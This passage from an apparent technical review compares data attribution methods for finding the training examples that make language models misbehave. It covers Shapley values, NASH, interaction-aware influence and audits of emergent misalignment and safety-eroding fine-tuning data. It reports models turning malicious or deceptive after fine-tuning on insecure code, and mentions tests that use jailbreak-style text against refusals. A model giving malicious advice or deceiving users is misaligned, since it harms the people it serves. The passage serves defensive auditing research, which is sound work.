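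Grouping by owner restores the equal split, with an Owen value of 1/4 for each of the first owner's copies. Grouping by content puts all three copies into one cluster, whose value then has to be divided between the owners. If the first owner's two copies came from two accounts, dividing the value equally between accounts would again give that owner 2/3. Burnat and Davidson note that the data alone cannot show whether two accounts with identical data belong to one owner or two. An auditor who only wants to find the harmful cluster does not need to answer this question.

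Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) show in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that an owner's total Shapley value never falls as the owner adds copies of their data, and that it approaches the utility of that data alone. They assume that the utility has diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing once another is present. The total approaches this limit because, with many copies in a random order, one almost always comes near the beginning, before other owners' data can make it redundant.

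Han and colleagues call a value replication-robust if copying never raises the owner's total. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out both qualify. They also construct a Robust Shapley value, which reduces the weight on small subsets, where copies gain the most. In one of their examples, an owner's data add 3 to an empty set, 2 on average to one other owner's data and 1 to two others' data. The owner's total then changes as follows:

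| Extra copies | Shapley | Banzhaf | Robust Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

Small changes to the copies do not help the owner much. If each altered copy adds at most ε once another is present, the owner gains at most (k + 1)ε by altering all k + 1 versions instead of copying exactly.

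The Robust Shapley value keeps symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom but gives up efficiency, so part of the utility is not assigned to anyone. This can also reduce what honest owners receive. If two owners have the same data and one adds a copy, the other owner's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4 under Banzhaf and to 1/6 under Robust Shapley, compared with 1/3 under the ordinary Shapley value.

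These allocations protect a data market but make an audit harder, because they penalise the duplication that hid the main cause in the first place. Adding up the values within each cluster of the nine-example case gives the right order only with the ordinary Shapley value:

| Cluster | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of Banzhaf values | Sum of Robust Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
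| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Burnat and Davidson tested clustering as a defence in a simulated market with eight owners. An owner who submitted duplicates under extra accounts received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times after clustering. But when the owner divided different examples among three accounts, the payment was 1.6 times the honest one with or without clustering, because the accounts had no similar examples for clustering to group.

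### Choosing a similarity measure

Clusters depend on how similarity is measured. Comparing text finds copies and shared templates but can miss paraphrases. Comparing embeddings can find paraphrases, but may also group examples that cover the same subject and train the model to do different things. Comparing gradients groups examples that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Because the gradient depends on the label as well as the prompt, it can separate examples with similar prompts but different labels. The gradient also depends on the model's current parameters, so the clusters may change during training.

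Ley and colleagues compared random groups with clusters based on raw features, on the model's internal representations and on gradients. Gradient clusters worked best throughout. The most important random groups of 64 were about half helpful and half harmful examples, while the most important gradient cluster contained only helpful ones. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered much more than the clustering algorithm. When they deleted 10% of the images, the loss was 1.91 with pixel clusters and 6.87 with embedding clusters, close to the 7.01 with the true classes. Changing the algorithm altered these figures by less than 2%.

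The auditor also has to choose a similarity threshold. Burnat and Davidson link two examples if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, exceeds the threshold. Examples connected by a chain of links form one cluster. The defence worked at thresholds of 0.90 and above with photographs from CIFAR-10, but with news articles it worked at 0.90 and failed at 0.95. Burnat and Davidson made near-copies by adding a little random noise to the embeddings. The photograph embeddings are long vectors, so the noise hardly changed their direction and the near-copies kept a similarity of about 0.9998. The text embeddings are much shorter, and their similarity fell to about 0.92. Real paraphrases may behave differently from random noise.

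If the threshold is too low, chains of moderately similar examples join unrelated data into one huge cluster. Burnat and Davidson suggest estimating beforehand the level at which unrelated data begin to chain together and the level at which known near-copies split into separate clusters. On a photograph collection they had not used to develop the method, it predicted a usable range from 0.78 to 1.00. The defence then failed at 0.75 and worked from 0.80 upwards.

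Clusters that are too small or too large can spoil the ranking. If the clustering splits group A into three pairs, each pair has a value of 0.20 and B moves to the top. If it merges A with C, the combined cluster has a value of 0.75, but an auditor who reads one random member has only a one-in-seven chance of seeing C.

### Harmful examples among look-alikes

Suppose a cluster contains 100 similar answers, one of which causes misbehaviour while the other 99 have no effect. The cluster's value correctly reflects the harm, but an auditor who reads one random member finds the cause only 1% of the time, and deleting the whole cluster removes 99 answers unnecessarily. Owen values solve this by giving the harmful answer the cluster's entire value. The problem is harder if the other 99 are good refusals that counteract the harmful answer. The cluster may then reduce misbehaviour overall and fall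 to the bottom of the ranking, so the auditor has no reason to open it.

Ley and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they used groups to find wrong labels. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how early the errors appeared in its ranking, with a random order scoring about 0.5. On QNLI, a dataset of question-and-sentence pairs, one influence method scored 0.667 with single examples and 0.508 with groups of 256. On CIFAR-10, however, another method's score rose slightly with large groups, from 0.700 to 0.707. An auditor who wants to flag individual bad examples should still keep the clusters small or score the members separately.

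### Groups that act only in numbers

Suppose again that A and B each need two copies to cause any misbehaviour, while one copy of C is enough. If the auditor keeps one representative per cluster before measuring utility, A and B both get a value of zero, and 85% of the misbehaviour seems to have no cause. Training on whole clusters gives A, B and C their earlier values of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

Even then, the auditor cannot tell from the values how many copies a group needs to have its effect, and has to train on parts of each cluster to find out. This number matters for removal, because leaving a group one copy short of it is enough to stop the effect. With a budget of six deletions, deleting all of A lowers the misbehaviour rate by 0.60, but deleting five copies from A and one from B lowers it by 0.85.

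## Scores that account for interactions between examples

To value clusters, the auditor must first decide which examples belong together. Several recent methods don't use clusters and still score each example individually, but they combine the scores so that a second copy of an example can count for less once the first is on the list.

### NASH: one Shapley value for each test case

An example's overall Shapley value is the average of its values on the separate test prompts, and this average hides which prompts the example affects. In the nine-example case, a copy from group A has a value of 1/6 on every prompt that depends on A and zero on the others, which averages to 0.10. NASH, the method proposed by Tian and colleagues, keeps the separate values:

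1. For every training example i and test case t, estimate φ(i, t), the Shapley value of i when the utility is the result on t alone.
2. For a candidate set S, add up its members' values on each test case.
3. Apply a concave function F, which flattens out as its input grows, to each total, and add up the results.
4. Start from the empty set and keep adding the example that raises this sum most, until the set has k members.

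The sum in step 3 is

J(S) = Σ over t of F(Σ over i in S of φ(i, t)), with F(x) = 1 − e^(−λx)

The positive number λ sets how quickly F flattens.

If F were linear, J would add up all the values, and each example would contribute its overall Shapley value times the number of test cases. Greedy selection would then return the original top-k ranking. With a concave F, credit on a prompt adds less to J when the selected set already has credit on that prompt. A second copy of an example gets credit on the same prompts as the first, so it adds less, while an example that affects only other prompts adds as much as it would have before the first copy was selected.

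In the nine-example case with λ = 2, the gains in J per test prompt are:

| Step | Next copy from A adds | Next copy from B adds | C adds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.130 | a copy from A |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.158 | 0.130 | a copy from B |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.058 | 0.130 | C |

NASH therefore reaches a utility of 1.00 with three examples, where the top-k ranking reaches 0.40.

The separate values take no extra training runs, because measuring average accuracy already requires the result on each test case. Once the values are estimated, selection is fast. Tian and colleagues chose 10,000 of 20,000 training examples, using 5,000 test cases, in about 53 seconds. Estimating the values takes most of the computation. For their smallest models, they used 500 random orders of 200 examples, or about 100,000 training runs.

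If no value is negative, J is monotone and submodular, so the greedy guarantee applies to J, though not to the true utility. Harmful examples break this condition. Tian and colleagues measured the violation with the submodularity ratio, which compares the sum of several examples' separate gains with their joint gain and is at least 1 for a submodular function. On a dataset of wind measurements, the lowest ratio they found was −6.28. It rose to 0.63 after they removed the 10% of examples with the lowest Shapley values, which greedy selection would rarely choose anyway, and to 0.85 after they removed 20%.

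### When a sum of Shapley values predicts utility

Tian and colleagues call a utility Shapley-informative if the sum of a set's Shapley values is a good guide to what the set achieves. More exactly, a utility v is (ε, δ)-Shapley-informative at size k if some function f satisfies

|v(S) − f(Σ over i in S of φ(i))| ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ for a random set S of k examples. An additive utility satisfies this with no error at all. Average accuracy generally doesn't, because sets with the same sum can cover different test cases.

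For a single test case, Tian and colleagues argue that the sum works much better. They assume that each training example is a consistent player, meaning that on a given test case it either never turns a right prediction wrong or never turns a wrong one right. With logistic regression on the wind data, about 0.025% of sampled contributions broke this rule for a typical example, and 0.16% did for the worst. But most contributions to a single prediction are zero and cannot break the rule, so the share among contributions that do change the prediction must be higher.

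From this assumption they derive a threshold for each test case. A random set whose total exceeds the threshold should usually get the case right, and a set whose total falls below it should usually get the case wrong. This guarantee is much weaker than they state. They put the error probability at about 0.4% for choosing 400 of 2,000 examples, but their formula gives about 50% with the numbers they use for this case. If random sets get a test case right half the time, the formula cannot give less than about 61%. The support for the idea is therefore mostly empirical. In the test case they plot, the totals separate right predictions from wrong ones well.

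### Is the ranking at fault, or the values?

Tian and colleagues tested NASH in six settings: logistic regression on three small datasets, BERT fine-tuned on two language tasks, and Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on a third, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In all six, NASH gave higher accuracy than random selection and top-k Shapley selection at every list length. Both the Shapley values and the reported accuracies come from validation data, which may favour a method that fits its choice to individual validation cases.

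They conclude that Shapley values are useful for selection and that the problem is adding them up linearly. Their best evidence is a comparison that keeps the values fixed and changes only F. An exponential, a power law and a logarithm all did better than a linear F, and the exponential did best.

But NASH also uses far more information than a ranking does, with thousands of values per example instead of one. This lets it solve the three-client problem, in which every client has an overall value of 1/3 whether or not clients 1 and 2 hold the same data. If they do, clients 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 on the same two sources, and client 3 has a value of 1 on the remaining source. NASH then picks client 3 and one of the duplicates for any λ. This does not contradict the proof that Shapley values cannot identify the better of two sets, because that proof concerns overall values.

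The values for single test cases still divide credit among copies, and F cannot always correct for this. With λ = 4 in the nine-example case, NASH picks a copy from A, a copy from B and then a second copy from A, for a utility of 0.85. One copy already causes misbehaviour on all of A's prompts, but the total there is only 1/6, so J can still rise substantially. In the dataset where 9,000 copies cause 90% of the misbehaviour, each copy has a value of 1/9,000 on its prompts. With λ = 5, NASH picks ten unique examples that together cause 1% of the misbehaviour, while with λ = 100 it picks ten copies and reaches 90%. Tian and colleagues found their results robust to the choice of λ, but their datasets had no added duplicate groups of this size.

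The problem lies partly in the Shapley values and not only in the ranking, because even a value for a single prompt does not show how many examples the behaviour needs. Suppose three examples affect a prompt. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3 whether the behaviour needs any one of them, any two, or all three. NASH therefore makes the same choice in all three cases and discounts the second and third examples, which is right if they are duplicates but wrong if they work only together.

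An auditor can use NASH to choose examples to read, but its list is less suitable for choosing examples to delete, because it tends to include only one or a few copies from a group and a deletion has to include them all.

### A pairwise term for influence functions

Influence functions have the same problem when an auditor adds up the estimates for single examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the sum with a term for every pair. Let f be the loss that the auditor measures on some test data. In an audit this could be the loss on a set of harmful answers, so that training examples that lower f make those answers more likely. Let d(i) be the influence estimate of how far the model's parameters move when example i is deleted, and d(S) the sum of these movements for a set S. Deleting S then changes f by about

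∇f · d(S) + ½ · d(S)ᵀ H_f d(S)

where ∇f is the gradient of f and H_f describes how f curves around the current parameters. The expression before the plus sign is the ordinary influence estimate. The other part is the correction, which equals half the sum, over all ordered pairs i and j in S, of

κ(i, j) = d(i)ᵀ H_f d(j)

When the auditor adds S instead of deleting it, the ordinary estimate changes sign and the correction stays the same.

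Suppose a model has one parameter w, currently 1, and its measured loss is w². Adding either of two copies of a training example lowers w by 0.4, and adding both lowers it by 0.8. One copy therefore reduces the loss from 1 to 0.36, and both reduce it to 0.04. The ordinary estimate of the reduction is 0.8 for each copy, or 1.6 for the two, which is more than the entire loss. The corrected estimates are 0.64 for one copy and 0.96 for both, which are exact here because the loss is quadratic.

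For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, Heo and colleagues derive

κ(a, b) = (p(a) − y(a)) · (p(b) − y(b)) · ⟨x(a), x(b)⟩

where p is the model's predicted probability of label 1, y the true label, and the angle brackets a measure of similarity between the inputs. The difference p − y is negative for examples labelled 1 and positive for those labelled 0. Two similar examples with the same label therefore have a positive κ: they push the model the same way, so adding both lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. Two similar examples with different labels have a negative κ. Heo and colleagues call such pairs complementary, because together they show the model where one class ends and the other begins. They extend the formula to neural-network classifiers, replacing the inputs with the gradients of the network's outputs.

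Two examples can be "complementary" in this sense only because their effects cancel. In the one-parameter model, suppose one example lowers w by 0.4 and another raises it by 0.4. Separately, they change the loss by −0.64 and +0.96, which adds up to +0.32. Together they leave the loss unchanged, so the pair does better than that sum.

The correction also leaves d(S) additive, so it does not capture amplification, where deleting some examples gives the remaining copies more weight. In the earlier average of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, the measured quantity is the parameter itself, so it has no curvature and the pairwise term is zero. The estimated change from deleting the four 10s therefore stays at 1.6, while the actual change is 8.

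Samyadeep Basu, Xuchen You and Soheil Feizi had proposed a different correction in 2020. They expanded the movement of the parameters to second order, whereas Heo and colleagues expand the measured loss. For the four 10s, their correction raises the estimate to 2.88, which is closer to 8 but still far below it. However, a neural network's trained parameters may not change smoothly as an example loses weight, and Basu and colleagues found that their estimates got worse on non-linear models.

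### Tests against retraining

Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a ResNet-9 network on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they formed 50 groups of similar training examples, usually 400 per group, and retrained from scratch without each group. In all six, the interaction-aware estimates had the highest rank correlation with the true change in test loss, exceeding that of ordinary influence by as much as 0.67. Adding Basu's correction made almost no difference in some cases and substantially lowered the correlation in others.

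To select training data, Heo and colleagues use the formula greedily. Each candidate's score includes its κ with every example already chosen, so near-copies of those examples become less attractive. They chose 13,534 examples, or 5%, from a pool of about 270,000 instructions, separately for each of seven target tasks, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The averages below are over five runs:

| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPU-hours for selection |
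|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction-aware influence | 66.85 | 52.69 | 31 |
| Random | 63.00 | 46.75 | – |
| NV-Embed (text similarity) | 61.82 | 57.97 | 109 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 61.17 | 41.83 | 315 |
| RDS+ (similarity of internal representations) | 61.09 | 58.44 | 23 |
| Additive influence | 57.31 | 19.35 | 31 |

The interaction-aware method beat random selection on all seven tasks and did best on five. Ordinary influence ranking used the same gradients but did worse than random selection on six. The greedy loop itself took about 50 seconds per task.

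Some of this gain over additive influence may come from leaving out outliers rather than avoiding redundancy, because the formula also includes κ(i, i), which penalises any example that would move the parameters a long way, whether or not it resembles the others. The comparison does not separate the two effects. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, though, ordinary influence chose examples from only a few classes when the budget was small, while the interaction-aware choices were as diverse as random ones.

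### The Linear Datamodeling Score

Most work on attribution uses a related test, the Linear Datamodeling Score, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the calculation:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half the dataset each.
2. Train a model on every subset and record its output on a test case.
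3. Predict that output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its members.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and outputs, and average it over the test cases.

The objection to this score is that step 3 assumes additivity. *Daunce* (2025) states this assumption, and *RL-IF* (2026) describes the score as measuring how well attributions work as a linear proxy for the data's collective influence. Heo and colleagues do not use the score's name for their own test because their estimates are not sums.

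The score compares the predictions with actual trained models, so it does not inherently reward additivity. If the effects of training examples interact, additive predictions become less accurate. But when every method has to predict with a sum, they all have the same limit on their accuracy, and comparing them with one another does not reveal that limit.

In the nine-example case, if each example has an even chance of being in a subset, all six copies from A are missing from an average of only 1 in 64 subsets. On the prompts that depend on A, the best additive prediction has a correlation of only 0.31 with the true result, compared with 0.82 for B's prompts and 1 for C's. The Banzhaf values are the additive scores that best fit these subsets, and they rank C and both copies from B at the top. A method could therefore match the best additive method on this test and still produce a list that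 misses the main cause.

The correlation can even be undefined. Suppose ten examples form five pairs, and a model misbehaves exactly when it trains on both members of at least one pair. All ten examples have the same Shapley value, so every five-example subset has the same sum, although some of these subsets cause misbehaviour and others do not.

The additive step is easy to drop. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) defines the score for any prediction about a subset, whether or not the prediction is a sum. The choice of subsets is harder to fix, because large random subsets nearly always contain some copies from every big group. Deleting groups of similar examples, as Heo and colleagues did, is a better test for an auditor who worries about duplicates. Auditors also usually delete a small part of the data, not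 half of it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that correlations fell sharply for every method when the subsets lacked only one example.

Random differences between training runs also lower the score. If q is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets, the noise left after averaging R runs multiplies the ordinary correlation by 1/√(1 + q/R). Vary and colleagues estimated a typical q of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, so even a perfect method would have a correlation of about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. They correct for this by estimating q from as few as two runs per subset, which reproduces the usual five-run score with between a fifth and a half of the training. The correction makes scores from different experiments easier to compare but does not address the problem of duplicates.

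### A learned group score

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed AirRep, which learns to predict the effect of a whole set of training examples. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each of about 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on other examples. They then trained an encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector, to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a test example x.

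For each training example i, AirRep computes s(i), the dot product of the vectors for i and x. The score of a set S is a weighted average:

Σ over i in S of α(i) · s(i), with α(i) proportional to e^|s(i)|

The weights α(i) add up to 1, so a few strongly related examples can outweigh hundreds of unrelated ones, and each further example of the same strength adds less than the one before.

AirRep had an average Linear Datamodeling Score of 0.26 on four instruction datasets that its encoder had not been trained on, compared with 0.18 for LoGra, an efficient version of influence functions. The gap was largest on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, where AirRep scored 0.46 and LoGra scored 0.27. Most of AirRep's improvement over the embedding model it started from came from training the encoder, which raised the average score from 0.08 to 0.20 with a plain average of the vectors. Using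 a weighted average instead raised it to 0.26. Adding similar weights to LoGra without further training hardly improved its score.

The encoder did not improve results on every task. In a separate test on SafeRLHF, Sun and colleagues found that the top-scoring training example had the same safety label as the test example in 87% of cases for AirRep and 91% for the original embedding model. AirRep may have scored lower because the encoder's training data contained no harmful content.

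The weights also reflect redundancy less than they might seem to, because they depend on how closely each training example relates to x, not on how closely the training examples relate to each other. For a single test prompt, two copies of one answer receive the same score as two different answers with the same s(i). As with NASH, the difference shows up only across several prompts.

### When three or more examples matter jointly

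Pairwise terms are not enough for groups of three or more duplicates. Suppose one copy of an example has an effect of 1 and further copies add nothing. For two copies, an exact formula counts 1 for each copy and subtracts 1 for the pair, giving 2 − 1 = 1. For three copies, which form three pairs, single and pairwise terms alone give 3 − 3 = 0. For six copies they give 6 − 15 = −9, although the true effect is still 1. The exact formula also needs terms for triples and larger combinations. Pairwise terms also fail when a behaviour requires three complementary examples, because no pair of them has any effect.

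Writing out all these terms is impossible for more than a few dozen examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses products instead. In the simplest version, the predicted utility of a set is a sum of R products. Each product has one factor per training group, and that factor takes one value if the group is present and another if it is absent. The effect of six copies is 1 minus a product that equals 1 when all six are absent and 0 otherwise, so it takes two products, counting the constant 1. The full nine-example utility takes three, because a single product can represent both the constant and C's effect. An effect that occurs only when three particular groups are all present takes one product.

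Heidari and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic task in which a model has to apply three operations in a row, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. They divided the training data into 24 groups, each teaching one operation, with several groups teaching the same one. They trained small models on random selections of groups, fitted different functions to 1,024 of the results, and predicted the rest. They also predicted the effect of deleting every group that teaches a required operation:

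| Fitted function | Error on unseen selections (1 = always predicting the average) | Error for joint deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Tensor network | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Including triples made the predictions for joint deletion worse than including only pairs. There are 2,024 possible triples among 24 groups, about twice the number of measurements available to fit them.

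The task was designed to have strong interactions, and the benefit was smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, an additive function explained 58% of the variation between subsets, a pairwise function 57% and a single tensor network 67%. On a news-classification task, the tensor network's estimates of Shapley values were only slightly more accurate than an additive function's. The method also needs hundreds of training runs for a few dozen groups, so an auditor with a large fine-tuning set would have to group the examples first.

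## Results from safety audits of language models

Most safety audits of language models have scored training examples one at a time. Researchers rank the examples, delete the highest-ranked ones, retrain the model and measure how often it still misbehaves. They mostly use gradient-based estimates such as influence functions, because computing Shapley values by retraining would take far too many runs. The experiments therefore test top-k rankings in general, and the Shapley value only indirectly.

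### Emergent misalignment

Much of this work studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations that weren't about programming. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not have this effect. Other researchers have since produced the effect with wrong medical advice and in several families of models. One explanation is that the bad examples strengthen a malicious persona the model learned earlier in training.

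When fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model give harmful answers, an auditor who searches the training data for text resembling those answers will probably miss the cause, because a flawed database query looks nothing like bad financial advice. Comparing gradients can still reveal the connection. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely each one's gradient matched those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time with a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. In the same models before the insecure-code fine-tuning, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so the connection was weak or absent until the misbehaviour had appeared. This is a drawback for screening data in advance, but an audit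 usually begins after the misbehaviour has appeared.

### Deleting a fifth of the bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all bad training examples contribute equally to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice, and repeated the main tests with advice about cars and education. Another language model rated ten answers to each of 44 general questions. It rated more than 95% of the answers as acceptable before fine-tuning, and about 45% as misaligned afterwards.

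Researchers scored each training example with an influence function, deleted 20% of the data (1,180 examples) and retrained the model 12 times for each deletion, varying the random seed and data order. For comparison, they also deleted examples at random and by the ratings of WildGuard, a classifier of harmful content.

| Examples deleted | Misalignment after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
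| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The ranking is clearly informative, but deleting the top fifth removes only a small part of the behaviour. The remaining 4,720 examples are also bad advice. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on all of it. A typical example therefore matters in a small training set but hardly at all in the full one. The same is true of an example in a large group of duplicates, although these examples are not copies of one another.

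The utility is also not monotone. Different selections of 5% of the data gave misalignment rates between 20% and 60%, and the full dataset gave 45%, so adding the rest of the data to the most harmful selection lowers the rate. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection assumes a monotone utility, so it does not apply here.

Fine-tuning on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect, which may be because the model was trained too little. 59 examples fill only four batches of 16, and the learning rate normally rises over the first ten steps. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% caused most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset, and the least influential 1% caused hardly any. An auditor who tests a short list by training on it should therefore repeat the examples before concluding that they are harmless.

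Paulo and colleagues checked the middle of the ranking by dividing the whole ranking into ten equal parts and training on each. The most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points below. In between, the rate mostly followed the ranking. The model also learned the narrow task less well from examples with low influence. After training on the least influential 20%, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full dataset.

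The scores depended on the model. Scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice dataset, and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Deleting examples chosen using another model's scores generally had less effect, so an auditor should compute the scores on the model under audit. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot be used to detect interactions between types of examples.

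### Concept Influence and clusters of training data

An influence function usually estimates how training examples affect the probability of particular answers. Kowal and colleagues argue that this favours examples that merely share words with those answers. Their method, Concept Influence, instead scores each training example by estimating how much it moves the model along a direction in its internal activations that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy.

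Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained. This lowered a judge's rating of how evil the model's answers were on all four datasets, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-scoring 10–20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, they report that the rating rose from about 1% to about 10%. But half of each dataset consists of good examples, so some of this increase may come from leaving those out.

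Scoring 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes with either method. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the trait's direction took 57 seconds. It worked well when the training data resembled the misbehaviour, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics answers that contained mistakes.

The same team also deleted clusters of training data. They defined the clusters with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. All the examples that activate a feature form one cluster, so an example can belong to several. They added up the influence of the examples in each cluster, deleted the clusters with the highest totals until they had removed a chosen share of the data, and retrained the model. They did this for one model and one dataset of neutral and extreme answers to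 opinion questions.

Concept Influence again changed the model more than ordinary influence functions did, mainly when 25–80% of the data was deleted. But the clusters were very broad. One covered slavery and race relations, and the top fifth contained 70% of all examples. An auditor can use such clusters to see which topics matter, but they are too large for a small deletion budget and do not isolate near-copies. Each cluster's score is a sum, like the group influence scores of Ley and colleagues, so it does not correct for redundancy. The experiment compared two ways of scoring clusters, but it did not compare deleting clusters with deleting single examples.

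Kowal and colleagues also tried their scores on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they kept only the 5% of examples that the fast shortcut ranked as safest, the instruction-following score was again 67 and the evil rating was 0.8. Most of the collection was therefore redundant for following instructions, so a large deletion harms that skill much less than its size suggests.

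### Filtering a complete post-training dataset

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when no example looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples. When they used gradients to choose the examples, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% when they chose the examples at random.

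Reddy and colleagues extended this approach to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compares a compressed version of each example's gradient with the gradients of about 43,000 unsafe answers from another dataset. It computes gradients only in the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, so processing all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They deleted the 20% of examples whose gradients matched most closely, almost 188,000, and fine-tuned several models on the rest, three times each.

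The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely when the experimenters added text designed to defeat its refusals. The alternatives are random deletion, deletion based on a language model's ratings of how unsafe each example looked, and the gradient method of He and colleagues.

| Model | Nothing deleted | Random 20% | 20% by language-model rating | 20% by He and colleagues' method | 20% by SimpleLoRIF |
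|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SimpleLoRIF gave the lowest rate for every model. The largest reduction was from 47.7% to 37.0%, a drop of 10.7 percentage points, which Reddy and colleagues report as a relative reduction of 22%. Improvements were smaller, at three to seven points, on a second safety test that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

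The ranking does not account for redundancy, but this does less harm when deleting 188,000 examples than when choosing a short list for someone to read. Near-copies have similar gradients and therefore similar scores, so the deletion is likely to remove whole groups of them. Reddy and colleagues use clusters only to group the unsafe answers that they compare with the training data. An example then ranks high if it closely matches any one kind of unsafe answer.

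How much they deleted also mattered. For Llama 3.2 1B, the same safety test gave these percentages:

| Share of data deleted | By language-model rating | By SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

Reddy and colleagues suggest that each method eventually starts deleting examples that support safety. The best number of deletions can therefore be smaller than the budget, as with cancellation in linear regression.

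It is less clear why the deleted examples were harmful. They included simple programming tasks, short arithmetic word problems and transcripts in which a program crashed. Reddy and colleagues speculate that direct, immediately helpful answers teach a model to comply with any request. They stress that this is only a pattern in the deleted data, and they did not test the explanation by deleting one of these categories and retraining.

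SimpleLoRIF improved models from three families, although all the gradients came from a Qwen model. This seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' finding that scores transfer poorly. Reddy and colleagues also saw poor transfer when studying emergent misalignment. When a misaligned Qwen model processed harmful answers from a misaligned Mistral model, insecure code outscored secure code only 24.7% of the time. They suggest that the link between insecure code and general misbehaviour is more specific to a model than the general weakening of safety they measured with Tulu 3.

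### Finding planted unsafe examples

The unsafe examples are easier to count when the researchers plant them. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues described earlier, deleting 100 suspects chosen by attribution made Llama-3-8B much safer than deleting 100 chosen by Llama-Guard. They ran three more experiments of this kind, with these percentages of unsafe test prompts answered harmfully:

| Model and planted data | Nothing deleted | 100 chosen by WildGuard | 100 chosen by Llama-Guard | 100 chosen by attribution | Trained on ordinary chats only |
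|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest-Response | 100 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 70 |

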